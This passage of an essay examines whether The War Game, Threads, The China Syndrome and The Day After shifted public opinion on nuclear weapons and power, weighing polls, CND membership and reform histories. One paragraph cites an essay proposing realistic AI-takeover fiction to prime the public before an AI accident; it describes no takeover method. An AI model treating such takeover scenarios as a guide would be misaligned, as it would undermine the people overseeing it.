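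Those activists were not winning many converts. CND had faded after the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Morrison (1986) found two waves of activity in *Cycles of Protest in the Post-War British Peace Movement*, from 1958 to 1960 and from 1981 to 1983, with the issue largely ignored in between. *The War Game* was available to campaigners for almost all of that quiet period, but no mass movement followed, despite the publicity from its Oscar and the scandal. A broadcast might have done better, but it would have faced the same lack of interest.

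### Threads

Alasdair Milne, a later director-general of the BBC, commissioned *Threads* after watching *The War Game*. The director, Mick Jackson, had already made a short BBC documentary on the effects of a nuclear explosion. He hired Barry Hines, a novelist and screenwriter with a feeling for working-class life in the north of England. The film had a budget of £400,000.

Jackson consulted scientists, doctors, psychologists and defense specialists. He based the attack and its damage on *Doomsday*, a 1983 study of Britain after a nuclear attack, and the government's plans on *War Plan UK*, the journalist Duncan Campbell's exposé of them. He also used the new theory of nuclear winter from a 1983 paper in *Science* by Carl Sagan and others, who calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight and bring on a deep cold. *Threads* was the first film of its kind to show this.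 Scientists still disagreed about how severe the cooling would be, so the film's nuclear winter rested on less settled research than its blast and burns.

Hines followed two families, the Kemps and the Becketts, where Watkins had followed a whole population. Their children, Jimmy and Ruth, plan to marry because she is pregnant. For much of the first half the couple decorate a flat, argue and half-listen to news of a crisis in Iran. The Kemps follow the government's real advice booklet, *Protect and Survive*, and build a shelter out of doors and mattresses before a one-megaton weapon explodes over Sheffield.

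Jackson cast little-known actors in *Threads* so that viewers would see ordinary people. Jimmy is never seen again. The council officials meant to run the city suffocate in a bunker under the town hall. Ruth gives birth alone in a barn, works in the fields for ten years and dies blind and prematurely aged. By then between 4 and 11 million people are left in Britain, and the children speak broken English.

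The Home Office was more open this time. Jackson and Hines spent a week at its training centre for officials who were supposed to run the country after an attack. When Jackson asked for the course notes, the Home Office gave him all of them, partly because refusing might suggest it had something to hide. Newspapers, campaigners and Campbell's book had already made civil defence a subject of public argument, so it had much less to protect than in 1965.

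BBC2 broadcast *Threads* on Sunday 23 September 1984. The film drew 6.9 million viewers, the channel's largest audience that week, and won four BAFTAs. Neil Kinnock, the Labour leader, wrote to thank Jackson and Hines. Jackson recalled that friends usually rang after one of his programmes but that nobody did that night. He later concluded that people had been sitting in silence or were too troubled to sleep.

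Most of the evidence about viewers is of this sort. It supports the claim that many people found *Threads* deeply upsetting, an effect officials had feared from *The War Game*. It can't show whether anyone changed their mind about nuclear weapons, or whether those who were upset had already been worried. Researchers did survey American viewers of *The Day After*, which had appeared ten months before *Threads*.

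### Missiles before films

In 1979 the British government agreed to take American cruise missiles, to be based at Greenham Common in southern England and Molesworth in the east. According to Hudson, a former general secretary of CND, more than 40 percent of people polled in April 1980 thought nuclear war was likely within ten years. That October over 80,000 people marched to Trafalgar Square under the slogan "Protest and Survive", a play on *Protect and Survive*, the booklet that the Kemps follow in *Threads*.

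| | CND national members | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 4,267 | Britain agrees to take cruise missiles |
| May 1983 | about 70,000 | |
| December 1983 | about 84,000 | The first missiles had arrived in November |
| 1984 conference | 110,000 | *Threads*, 23 September |
| 1985 conference | 110,000 | *The War Game* and *Threads* on successive nights in summer |
| November 1986 | 84,000 | |

The first figure comes from Hudson, the second from Morrison, and the others from Lewis's *Spirit and Numbers in CND* (1986). Julian Lewis campaigned against CND and later became a Conservative MP, so he had no motive to exaggerate its size. Penner (1984) also reports a membership of over 80,000 in December 1983. Hudson's counts differ a little, at 90,000 for 1984 and more than 100,000 for 1985. Estimates of crowds differ far more. For the Hyde Park demonstration on 22 October 1983, CND claims 400,000,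 LSE gives about 300,000, and Lewis (1997) cites an aerial survey that found fewer than 100,000.

According to conference figures, about three-quarters of CND's membership growth between 1979 and the peak had happened by December 1983, nine months before *Threads* was broadcast. CND reported at the time that it was gaining 1,000 members a week, a rate that would have brought it to 110,000 by the following summer, before the film was shown. The 1984 conference probably took place after the broadcast, since CND met in December in 1983 and in November in 1986, so *Threads* may account for some of the last recruits. But membership didn't rise over the following year, as it should have if the film had a large effect.

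Morrison explains both waves without relying on a film. In her account, tension between the superpowers builds, the government announces or deploys a new weapon, and one or two years of intense protest follow. The arrival of cruise missiles fits this pattern well. Protesters knew the weapon's name, when it would arrive and where it would be based, and they could camp outside the fence.

The movement also influenced *Threads*. Sheffield's council had declared the city a nuclear-free zone, which made it sympathetic to the filming. Most of the extras were CND supporters, and Karen Meagher, who played Ruth, was a member. The BBC might not have commissioned the film if the missiles had not already revived the subject. CND's rentals of *The War Game* in the early 1980s likewise served people whom the missiles had made curious. A film could help keep them interested and perhaps persuade them to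 join, but that effect would be hard to see in national membership totals.

### Were the officials right?

In 1965, officials thought that a drama might spread despair and reopen the argument over Britain's nuclear weapons. If drama had that power, *Threads* and the delayed broadcast of *The War Game* should have done both. The BBC showed the two films on 31 July and 1 August 1985, with *Threads* moving to the more popular BBC1. CND's membership was the same at that year's conference as at the previous one, and by November 1986 it had fallen by 26,000. The missiles stayed until American and Soviet leaders agreed to abolish them.

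Support for unilateral disarmament, meaning that Britain would give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did, seems to have changed little over the whole period. It peaked in 1960 and has stayed near 25 percent ever since, according to a history of CND on Connexions, an online library for activists. Hudson says that polls in 1983 found clear majorities against cruise missiles, Trident submarines and American nuclear bases. These findings are compatible because people could reject a particular new weapon without wanting Britain to disarm alone. Labour adopted unilateral disarmament before *Threads* appeared, and lost the 1983 election.

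Hines said he wanted to step aside from politics and show what would happen if prevention failed. This left viewers to choose between disarmament and deterrence. *Threads* also suggested no action they could take, a common weakness of messages that try to change behavior through fear.

The 1980s are an imperfect test of what would have happened in 1965. The first realistic nuclear attack on British television would have shocked viewers more than the second or third, and viewers in 1965 had seen little that contradicted the official advice. The War Game might well have caused a bad few weeks for Wilson's government. Trend predicted little more than that in his notes, and he doubted how well the argument would stand up. Later writers have claimed much more for the film than he did.

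*Threads* has lasted better as a television drama than as a political influence. After 1985 the BBC did not repeat it until October 2003, on BBC Four. In January 2018 the journalist Julie McDowall organized a mass home viewing to press for another broadcast, which came on 9 October 2024, also on BBC Four. A bandaged traffic warden with a rifle, on screen for about thirty seconds, has become a Halloween costume and an action figure. In April 2025 Warp Films, the company behind the television drama *Adolescence*, took an option to develop *Threads* as a series. The Independent's *CND membership booms after nuclear U-turn* reports that CND had shrunk from its peak of 110,000 members to 32,000 by the mid-2000s, and that it saw a 300 percent rise in new members after Tony Blair's government backed new nuclear power stations.

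## The China Syndrome and Three Mile Island

*The China Syndrome*, an American thriller about a near accident at a nuclear power plant, opened on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Threads* and *The War Game* depicted nuclear attacks that never happened, whereas this film was followed by a similar real event in the same country. The pairing is close to a natural test of fiction against real disaster, but an awkward one, because the accident happened before anyone could measure the film's effect on its own.

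### The film and its critics

In *The China Syndrome*, Kimberly Wells, a television reporter who usually covers subjects like singing telegrams, is visiting a Californian nuclear plant when the operators drain water from the reactor because they think it holds too much. Then one of them taps a stuck gauge, and it drops to show that the core is almost uncovered. The utility calls this a routine malfunction, and Wells's station refuses to air the footage her cameraman shot in secret. Jack Godell, the shift supervisor, discovers that a contractor has faked the X-rays of the plant's welds. When his bosses ignore him, he seizes a guard's gun, takes over the control room and demands to speak on live television. Armed police break in and kill him.

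The film's title comes from a joking term that nuclear experts began to use in the 1960s for an accident in which an overheated core melts through the floor of the plant and into the earth, as if heading for China. A physicist in the film tells Wells that such an accident could "render an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable." The film shows two narrow escapes and a shooting, but no meltdown.

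The filmmakers, like Carson, built their story from real events. A gauge had stuck at the Dresden plant outside Chicago in 1970. Three engineers who had resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in 1976, calling nuclear power a "technological monster", advised on the production. One of the engineers in the film has the same name as one of them. Jane Fonda, who played Wells, said that the target was greed, not nuclear energy. The director admitted that the film was "not impartial", according to *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator.

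The nuclear industry began responding to *The China Syndrome* before the accident at Three Mile Island. Pronuclear groups sent information packets to news organizations, and one utility executive said the film had "no scientific credibility." Another complaint was that it amounted to "character assassination of an entire industry." General Electric withdrew its sponsorship of a Barbara Walters television special that included an interview with Fonda. About a week before the accident, the Carolina Power and Light Company reminded readers in a memo, reprinted in The Sun Magazine's *Truth Is Stranger*, that the film, like all entertainments, required "a suspension of disbelief."

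Some of these objections were fair. Godell threatens to "flood containment with radiation", which Walker calls nonsensical, and the film implies that an overheated core must melt its way out of the plant. But the companies had based their reply on the claim that the whole story was far-fetched, and they were still making it when the accident began. On 29 March the Harrisburg *Patriot* printed *N-Plant Gone Haywire* (Gillette, 1979), about the "nationwide controversy" over the film's accuracy. The *Patriot* also quoted an unnamed utility official who said he couldn't think of a worse time for an accident, "coincidental with the China Syndrome".

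### Twelve days later

Early on 28 March, a relief valve at the plant's second reactor stuck open and cooling water escaped. The instruments led the operators to believe that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and the core overheated. The operators in the film had made almost the same mistake. The resemblance was less of a coincidence than it seemed, because a similar sequence had occurred at an Ohio reactor in 1977, where an operator closed a valve in time. That same year, an engineer drafted a warning that this kind of reading could mislead a crew, but no one acted on it.

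For the next five days nobody could tell the public what was happening inside the reactor. A vice president of Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, first claimed the accident was not serious, and another spokesman said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown." Then the NRC said a meltdown was possible. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children to leave the area, and experts worried that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode.

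The three television networks devoted 40 percent of their evening news to the accident in the first week, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Time* wrote that the plant spokesman's statements sounded as if they came from the film's script, and *Newsweek* illustrated its coverage with pictures from the film. *Time* also put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare", according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader had been asking for such a cover for years. He wrote in *Harrisburg* that he had once spent nearly an hour urging *Time*'s editor-in-chief to run one, but that the magazine's first cover story on the controversy "had to await Three Mile Island."

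The film drew reviews and a dispute among experts, but the accident drew saturation coverage and so accounts for most of the attention. The accident also brought attention to the film. An essay in the film journal Jump Cut observed that viewers could no longer watch the film without thinking of Three Mile Island. The essay also criticized journalists for treating the timing as an interesting coincidence and ignoring the film's effect on public attitudes.

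### What the polls can separate

| Poll | For building more plants | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, August 1975 | 63% | 19% |
| *New York Times*–CBS, July 1977 | 69% | 21% |
| Harris, October 1978 | 57% | about 28% |
| Harris, 4–5 April 1979 | 52% | 42% |
| *New York Times*–CBS, 5 April 1979 | 46% | 41% |

The figures come from Walker, except for the October 1978 opposition figure, which follows from the two-to-one ratio that *Resources*' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports. None of these polls was taken between the film's release and the accident. Harris had last asked five months before the film opened, and the *Times* and CBS 20 months before. The April results therefore combine the effects of the film, the accident and any drift already under way.

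Opinion was already drifting against nuclear power before the film. In the Harris polls, support fell by 6 points in the three years before its release and by 5 points in the six months that included both the film and the accident. Over the same periods, opposition rose by about 9 points and then by about 14. Many of the new opponents seem to have been undecided before, since the undecided share shrank from 18 percent in 1975 to 6 percent in April 1979. So the events of spring 1979 made nuclear power a more prominent issue as well as turning people against it.

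Box-office receipts put a rough limit on how much the film alone could have changed national opinion. It took $4.35 million in its opening weekend, which is about 1.7 million people at roughly $2.50 a ticket. If three times as many had seen it by 28 March, and all were adults who switched from supporting nuclear power to opposing it, national support would have fallen by about 3 points. A realistic figure would be a small fraction of that. The film could still have influenced people who only read about it, and it could have changed how its viewers took the news from Pennsylvania, but a national poll would barely show the first effect and cannot isolate the second.

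Most people still supported nuclear power after the accident. In a Gallup poll of 6–9 April, 63 percent thought it somewhat or extremely important to build more plants, and 65 percent opposed closing the existing ones. But only 38 percent would approve of a plant in their own community, down from 55 percent in 1977.

Support for nuclear power recovered briefly after a few months and then fell again, partly because the official report on the accident brought a second wave of coverage, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island*. Opposition to building more plants later rose without a new Hollywood film, reaching 78 percent of Americans by May 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union.

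### Protest before and after

The antinuclear movement was well established by the time the film appeared. In May 1977 about 2,000 people occupied the site of two proposed reactors at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and police arrested more than 1,400 of them. Protesters in Indiana, Oklahoma, Alabama and elsewhere copied their tactics. In 1976 antinuclear ballot measures had lost by two to one in California and failed in six other states, but in 1978 Montana's voters approved sharp restrictions. That year a survey asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon to rank thirty risks by the deaths each caused. Both groups put nuclear power first, ahead of smoking and cars.

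Crowds at protests against nuclear power grew much larger after the accident. Over the weekend of 7–8 April, activists held ten demonstrations around the country, including one of about 7,000 people in San Francisco against the Diablo Canyon plant. On 6 May, between 65,000 and 75,000 people marched in Washington, the largest US protest against nuclear power up to that time. On 23 September, nearly 200,000 rallied in lower Manhattan during a series of benefit concerts at Madison Square Garden.

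The film gave the movement a star in Fonda, who spoke in Washington. But a spokesman for the Clamshell Alliance, which had organized the Seabrook occupation, credited the accident, saying of the April rallies that "last week's accident really touched the hearts and nerves of a lot of people." The accident gave the movement a specific place and date, and frightened residents, and the movement already had the speakers and experience to draw attention to them. If the reactor had failed in 1969, far fewer people would have been ready to march.

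### The reforms

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. Its report of 30 October 1979 made 44 recommendations. It blamed people more than faulty equipment, citing "shallow" operator training, badly designed control rooms and a regulator that "sometimes erred on the side of the industry's convenience". A proposal to stop issuing construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the commissioners.

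Many of the changes responded to specific failures at Three Mile Island. Communications had been very poor, so the NRC installed dedicated telephone lines to every operating reactor. It expanded its resident inspector program, tightened the licensing of senior operators and suspended new licenses while it decided what else to require. Nobody had been ready to evacuate the area, so in August 1980 the NRC ruled that no new plant could operate without a satisfactory emergency plan. Planners had to prepare for direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles of a reactor and for contaminated food within about fifty. The industry, fearing that one badly run plant could ruin every other company, founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards and embarrass poor performers.

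Critics thought the reforms inadequate. A year after the accident, the head of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Time, in *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, that it was "dismaying" how little the industry and the NRC had done. Walker gives the reforms more credit, citing safety indicators that improved steadily from the mid-1980s.

Walker traces these reforms to the investigations and gives the film no part in them. The film's villains are a contractor who fakes weld inspections and executives who silence a whistleblower, so a response to it would presumably have concentrated on fraud and protecting whistleblowers. The Kemeny Commission concentrated instead on training, instruments and communication, which supports his account. An official NRC report did call the film's effect "immeasurable", but it meant the effect on public perceptions of the accident, and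 the word could mean either that the effect was huge or that nobody could measure it. The film's clearest result was that it gave Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, the idea for another film, *The Day After*.

### Did the film end reactor building?

American reactor orders had fallen by more than nine-tenths before *The China Syndrome* was released, although the film is popularly blamed for the industry's decline, for example in the headline of Birth.Movies.Death.'s *How THE CHINA SYNDROME Brought Down The Nuclear Power Industry* (2019). American utilities ordered 23 reactors in 1971, 39 in 1972 and 44 in 1973, or about 35 a year. From 1975 to 1978 they ordered 11 in total, fewer than three a year.

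Much of the collapse had financial causes. The oil crisis that began in 1973 drove up utilities' fuel bills and worsened inflation, which made construction loans expensive. A recession also slowed growth in demand for electricity. Reactors cost more to build than coal plants, so utilities cut them first. By late 1975 they had deferred 122 of 191 nuclear projects and canceled nine. In March 1978 *Business Week* warned that the industry might "collapse altogether". Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident.

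The accident still made matters worse. The new rules raised the cost of plants under construction, utilities canceled 28 by early 1985, and new orders stopped altogether. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident itself halted the growth of the US reactor fleet. The order figures don't fully support this, because orders had already fallen by nine-tenths and might have reached zero anyway. Their claim is more plausible for plants already on order, some of which utilities abandoned when they were nearly complete. Even so, construction continued, and the last reactors ordered before the accident received their operating licenses in the 1990s.

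This suggests that the film had little direct effect on the industry. The Birth.Movies.Death. article is more careful than its headline and raises the better question of whether Three Mile Island would have had the same significance for the public without the film.

### A disaster without deaths

Nobody died at the time, and government experts estimated that the accident would cause about one additional cancer death among the people living within fifty miles. When engineers were able to examine the core years later, they found that much of it had melted but the steel vessel around it had held, so the China syndrome had not occurred. Yet in 1989 the journalist Henry Fairlie called Three Mile Island "an emblem of catastrophe" in the American mind, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994). A children's book series on disasters later included a volume on the accident, alongside one on the *Titanic*.

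In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists Gamson and Modigliani sorted decades of coverage in television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns into frames. A frame is a central idea that people use to understand what an event is about, and a single image or phrase can call it to mind. In the 1950s the dominant frame was progress. By the late 1970s, competing frames included public accountability, the idea that companies and captured regulators put profit before safety, and runaway technology, the idea that people had built something they could no longer control. Gamson and Modigliani count *The China Syndrome* among the images their readers would recognize instantly.

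*The China Syndrome* tells a story about accountability, and its title evokes a technology that nobody can stop. According to Big Think, these became the two main ways of interpreting the Three Mile Island accident. When Metropolitan Edison issued reassurances and then withdrew them, the film had recently given reporters and viewers a vivid example of a lying utility.

Earlier accidents give this account some support. In October 1966, part of the core melted at the Fermi reactor near Detroit, and the public barely noticed. There was no national movement against nuclear power yet, and few Americans had heard anyone argue that reactors were out of control. In March 1975, when the movement was already strong, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems, but it never became a national symbol. The film may have made the difference in 1979, but Three Mile Island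 also lasted five days, involved a partial evacuation and had a hydrogen bubble that might explode. The sociologist Allan Mazur, whose work Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media* summarizes, credits both the film and journalists' easy access to the area.

Gamson and Modigliani also treat media coverage and public opinion as parallel systems, in which people combine what they see in the media with their own experience and what others tell them. So people do not automatically adopt the frame that dominates the news. Nader and the Union of Concerned Scientists had also been promoting the two frames in the film for years, and most people who followed the accident had not seen the film in a theater.

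The evidence is consistent with a film giving people an interpretation of a later event, which is a narrower role than substituting for a real disaster. The event has to happen soon after the film and resemble the story closely enough for people to make the comparison themselves. The interpretation can also be wrong. The film had taught viewers to expect a cover-up, and after the accident a congressional adviser concluded that the utility had withheld important information on the first day. An NRC inquiry instead found confusion and poor communication, and no proof of deliberate concealment, though two of the five NRC commissioners remained unconvinced.

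*Lessons from Three Mile Island* suggests that people worried about artificial intelligence might release realistic fiction about an AI takeover before the first serious AI accident, so that the public would be readier to see the accident as a warning. The essay is based on one example and, by its author's account, about 50 hours of work. Timing would be the main difficulty, since no campaign could plan to release a film twelve days before an accident. A film released too early might be forgotten before the accident, and one about the wrong kind of failure could lead reformers to blame the wrong cause.

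## The Day After and the nuclear freeze movement

About 100 million Americans, more than two in five, watched ABC's broadcast of *The Day After* on 20 November 1983, while *Threads* drew about one Briton in eight. Several teams of researchers questioned Americans before and after ABC's film, which nobody did for *Silent Spring* or *The China Syndrome*, so the evidence about its effect on public opinion is much better.

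### A war in Kansas

The film follows people in Kansas City and in Lawrence, a university town 37 miles away, as a crisis over Berlin turns into a war in Germany. Russell Oakes, a surgeon, travels to Lawrence to teach, and the Dahlbergs, a farming family, prepare for a daughter's wedding. American missiles launch from nearby silos, and Soviet ones arrive about half an hour later. The attack takes a few minutes of screen time. In the next hour of the film, the survivors fall ill from radiation, the government asks farmers to scrape the contaminated topsoil off their fields, and squatters kill Jim Dahlberg on his own land. Oakes, who is dying, finds his house in ruins, and a stranger camping there offers him an onion. The film ends with a warning that a real attack would probably be worse.

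Brandon Stoddard, the ABC executive behind *The Day After*, called the film apolitical, and it leaves unclear which side launched its missiles first. The Defense Department would help with the production only if the script blamed the Soviet Union, and the filmmakers refused. They also cut a reference to the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to place in West Germany, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception.

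The screenwriter, Edward Hume, took his facts from disarmament campaigners and from government studies of what nuclear weapons do. One of these studies, a 1979 report for Congress, had an appendix on Charlottesville, Virginia, that caught the filmmakers' attention, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Day After*. Some officials in Washington were then promoting the idea that a nuclear war would be easy to survive, which none of Hume's sources supported. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, had told a reporter that people could shelter in ditches covered with doors and dirt, and that with enough shovels "everyone is going to make it". The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions of dollars to "call Ronald Reagan a liar".

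### How the freeze campaign used the film

The nuclear freeze was a campaign for the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In 1982 polls, as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, though about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honor one.

Freeze groups obtained unauthorized copies of the film and began planning in late summer. Janet Michaud, of the Committee against Nuclear War, told the *New York Times* that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue". The national organizations sent local activists kits that explained how to set up information tables, canvass neighborhoods and hold viewing parties where newcomers could watch and discuss the film with others. Some of the suggested discussion questions came from a viewer's guide that ABC had helped produce. A speaker's manual prepared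 local members for interviews. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programs and 100 radio programs around the time of the broadcast.

The organizers worried about looking like radicals. Theo Brown, of the group Ground Zero, proposed using the American flag at events, and the leaders of the main groups wanted advertisements to list both a national telephone number and local ones answered by local organizers. A separate coalition set up a national line, 800-NUCLEAR, which offered callers a free kit with advice on writing to Congress and joining a freeze group. ABC refused to run the coalition's advertisement during the film or in the 48 hours after it, so viewers who were shaken at eleven o'clock on Sunday night had to find out for themselves what the campaign wanted them to do.

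More than 500 people held candles at the war memorial in Lawrence that night, and activists held a similar vigil in Kansas City. At a town hall meeting the next day, the mayor of Lawrence offered his town to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, as a place for disarmament talks. These events drew a good deal of coverage, partly because viewers had just seen both cities destroyed in the film.

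### The White House answers

Reagan's staff had also seen the film early. Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, watched it on 2 November. The next day he warned Edwin Meese, the president's counselor, that it "could have a significant effect on public opinion" (Hopkins 1983, in *The Day After*, a folder of White House papers). He proposed that Reagan speak on television for five minutes just before the film began. This would reach nearly everyone about to watch without enlarging the audience, as a speech earlier in the week might.

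More than two weeks before the broadcast, Hopkins, a White House official, also drafted a newspaper article advising conservatives on how to respond. He told them not to mock the film's dialogue, criticize ABC for showing it, complain about its bias, deny that nuclear war was possible or argue about how much damage it would do, because he thought the film made such arguments look petty. They should instead agree that nuclear war would be horrible and discuss how to prevent it. A freeze, he argued, would leave thousands of warheads aimed at American cities, so everything in the film could still happen. He then retold the plot with a freeze causing the war by tempting the Soviet Union to attack. "The script could have been written just as credibly this way", he added. The basic weakness of fiction as evidence is that a writer can use the same disaster to support opposite policies.

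In *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, Powell (2023) describes a wider plan set out in a memo of 9 November. The National Security Council would write talking points for Reagan's appointees and friendly columnists, a digest of the president's arms-control policies for the press, and answers for commanders at military bases around the world. Radio and television talk shows would get a phone number for reaching Defense Department officials. In *The Apocalypse will be Televised*, Underwood (2011) finds that the White House was also prepared to use red-baiting.

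Reagan's allies outside the government were less restrained. The Reverend Jerry Falwell called the film a "pre-emptive strike" against deterrence and demanded equal time on ABC, and his organization, the Moral Majority, threatened to boycott the film's advertisers. William Rusher, the publisher of *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Overpeck thinks this quarrel increased the audience, which estimates before the broadcast had put at between 30 and 80 million.

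Secretary of State George Shultz gave the administration's main reply in a live discussion that ABC broadcast right after the film. Speaking from his living room, he told viewers that the film showed nuclear war to be "simply not acceptable", and that American policy had rested on this view for decades. The host, Ted Koppel, asked him twice what ordinary citizens could do. Shultz first suggested that they support the president's policies; the second time, he avoided the question. Later a studio audience member asked whether everything in the film would still be possible under a freeze, as Hopkins had argued. The astronomer Carl Sagan answered only that a freeze would be an excellent first step.

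In *A chance for a propaganda coup?*, Hänni (2016) finds that the administration and conservative groups succeeded in shifting the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to how to prevent one. The shift helped them because deterrence was an answer to the question of prevention, whereas nobody could defend the events in the film. He also finds that officials made an unprecedented effort not to attack the film or its producers in public. The discussion program fits his account well, but the evening news fits it less well. David Rubin and Constance Cummings, whose 1989 study Powell cites, found that network journalists accepted the view that no one would survive a nuclear war and did little to open a debate about policy. It is also hard to credit the campaign with preserving support for Reagan's policies, because the polls might have come out the same way without it.

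### The quiet night

Doctors, teachers and psychiatric associations had prepared for widespread distress. Physicians for Social Responsibility asked members to clear their schedules for the Monday after the broadcast, and ABC opened a line for distressed viewers. The White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them, and ABC received about 1,000, mostly in favor of the film. But few people called the counseling lines. An operator in Washington told a reporter that people seemed to have had "a thoughtful reaction, not a panicked one".

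Newspapers quoted children who were frightened by *The Day After*, and one who asked when the scary part would start. Researchers who surveyed parents the next night found that the film had upset older children more than younger ones, but had not been very upsetting overall. Daniel, a psychiatrist at Vanderbilt University, complained that after so many warnings there was little systematic record of the film's psychological effects.

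A television crew visited two families who had taken opposite sides in demonstrations before the broadcast. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, saw the film as a slap in the face for complacent people. The Levys, who supported deterrence, saw it as propaganda designed to make Americans disarm. Both families thought it was an argument against deterrence, and each judged it by what they already believed.

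### What the surveys found

Some researchers conducted telephone interviews the evening the film aired. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random national samples shortly before and after the film. They also tracked behavior through messages to the White House, Congress and ABC and by checking with counseling services and antinuclear groups. Views of nuclear weapons and nuclear war did not change, and no new movement appeared. The only surprise was a rally effect that helped Reagan, similar to the boost presidents often receive in a real crisis.

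Histories of the film also cite a George Washington University poll that found the same level of support for the freeze before and after the broadcast. This is almost certainly the same study, since one of its researchers, William Adams, was at that university according to EPPC (1987), a newsletter item from a conservative think tank in Washington. *Time* reported in early December that one poll had found more support for Reagan's nuclear policies after the film and less expectation of war. That poll may also be the same study, so the case that the film changed nobody's mind depends heavily on a telephone survey conducted on one evening.

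The psychologists Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) found much larger effects in *Fallout From The Day After*. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and the same people again afterward, asking how much they thought about nuclear war, how it made them feel, how likely they considered it, and whether they expected or wanted to survive one. They also asked whether people believed their own political actions could help prevent a war, and whether they planned to take any.

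After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more and felt more passive and depressed about it. They rated their chances of survival lower, had less desire to survive, and had less faith that anything they did would help. But more people, especially viewers, intended to take part in antinuclear activities. Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute partly to the publicity.

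The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman reported in 1985 that the film affected how much nuclear war was on people's minds, and what they knew about it, more than it affected their attitudes. This fits both of the other studies, and it would explain why Adams and his colleagues found almost no change in views of policy.

*When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert et al., 1985), a conference paper, predicted that viewers would become less inclined to try to stop nuclear war, because the film frightened them without showing a way to remove the threat. The researchers gave questionnaires to 63 undergraduates before and after the film, and to 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterward. Non-viewers became more favorable toward nuclear warfare over the same period, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that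 discussion of the film made non-viewers think about the subject without its images to make their thoughts more negative. That is possible, but the students had chosen whether to watch, and most other studies of the film did not find this pattern.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from when the researchers asked their first questions. By the evening of 20 November, Americans had been reading about the film for more than a month. Suppose that 40 percent of people often thought about nuclear war in early November, that the publicity raised this to 50 percent by the night of the broadcast, and that the film itself raised it to 52 percent. Researchers who began their survey two weeks earlier would find a gain of 12 points, and those who began that evening would find a gain of 2. Schofield and Pavelchak measured the effect of the whole public event, while Adams and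 his colleagues measured little more than the effect of the broadcast.

Other news also broke during the longer gap. On 23 November, three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe as the first Pershings arrived in West Germany. If some of the second interviews took place after that, the walkout could account for part of the gloom. Sagan had also announced the theory of nuclear winter three weeks before the broadcast, on 30 October, in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with some 80 million readers. On the other hand, people questioned late on 20 November had just seen the secretary of state reassure them, which might explain some of the rally toward Reagan.

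Question wording mattered too, because a poll about policy would miss a rise in salience or fear. Schofield and Pavelchak asked people about their plans, while Adams and his colleagues looked for actions such as letters, calls and new memberships. Both findings could be correct if many people meant to write to Congress and never did.

If eight in ten people already supported a freeze, a film could win over at most the other two, and worry about nuclear war was already high. Powell uses a question about whether the possibility of nuclear war worried people "a lot", "a little" or not at all, which pollsters working for *Time* repeated in the same words.

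| End of survey | Worried a lot | What had happened since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 1983 | 51% | |
| 22 September 1983 | 59% | A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September |
| 8 December 1983 | 60% | Nuclear winter, *The Day After* and the Soviet walkout |

The 8-point rise came before the film, over a summer that ended with a real attack on a passenger plane that killed everyone aboard. The attack was a focusing event in the strict sense, although it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. By September, 86 percent of people were already worried at least a little, compared with 85 percent in December.

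Another of Powell's comparisons suggests the film had somewhat more effect. In the December survey, 18 percent of people named nuclear war as the country's main problem, against an average of 9 percent in polls over the year. The issue does seem to have become more salient, though the yearly average mixes questions with different wording. Even in December, 52 percent named the economy. Powell also averages polls on whether a nuclear war was likely or inevitable. The share who thought so peaked at about 40 percent in 1982, the year before the film.

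The effect on salience doesn't seem to have lasted. Six months after the broadcast, a *New York Times* reporter wrote about high school students in the New York and Chicago areas who had discussed the film. One, about to vote for the first time, thought it had helped make nuclear weapons a major issue for him. Another called it a "flop" that he and his friends had stopped talking about after a few days.

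### A movement past its peak

The freeze movement had reached its height before anyone saw the film.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 1982 | Between 500,000 and a million people march in New York |
| August 1982 | The House of Representatives rejects a freeze resolution by two votes |
| Autumn 1982 | Voters approve freeze measures in eight of nine states |
| 4 May 1983 | The House passes a freeze resolution, 278 to 149 |
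| 31 October 1983 | The Senate votes the freeze down, 58 to 40 |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts *The Day After* |
| 6 November 1984 | Reagan wins 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supports a freeze |

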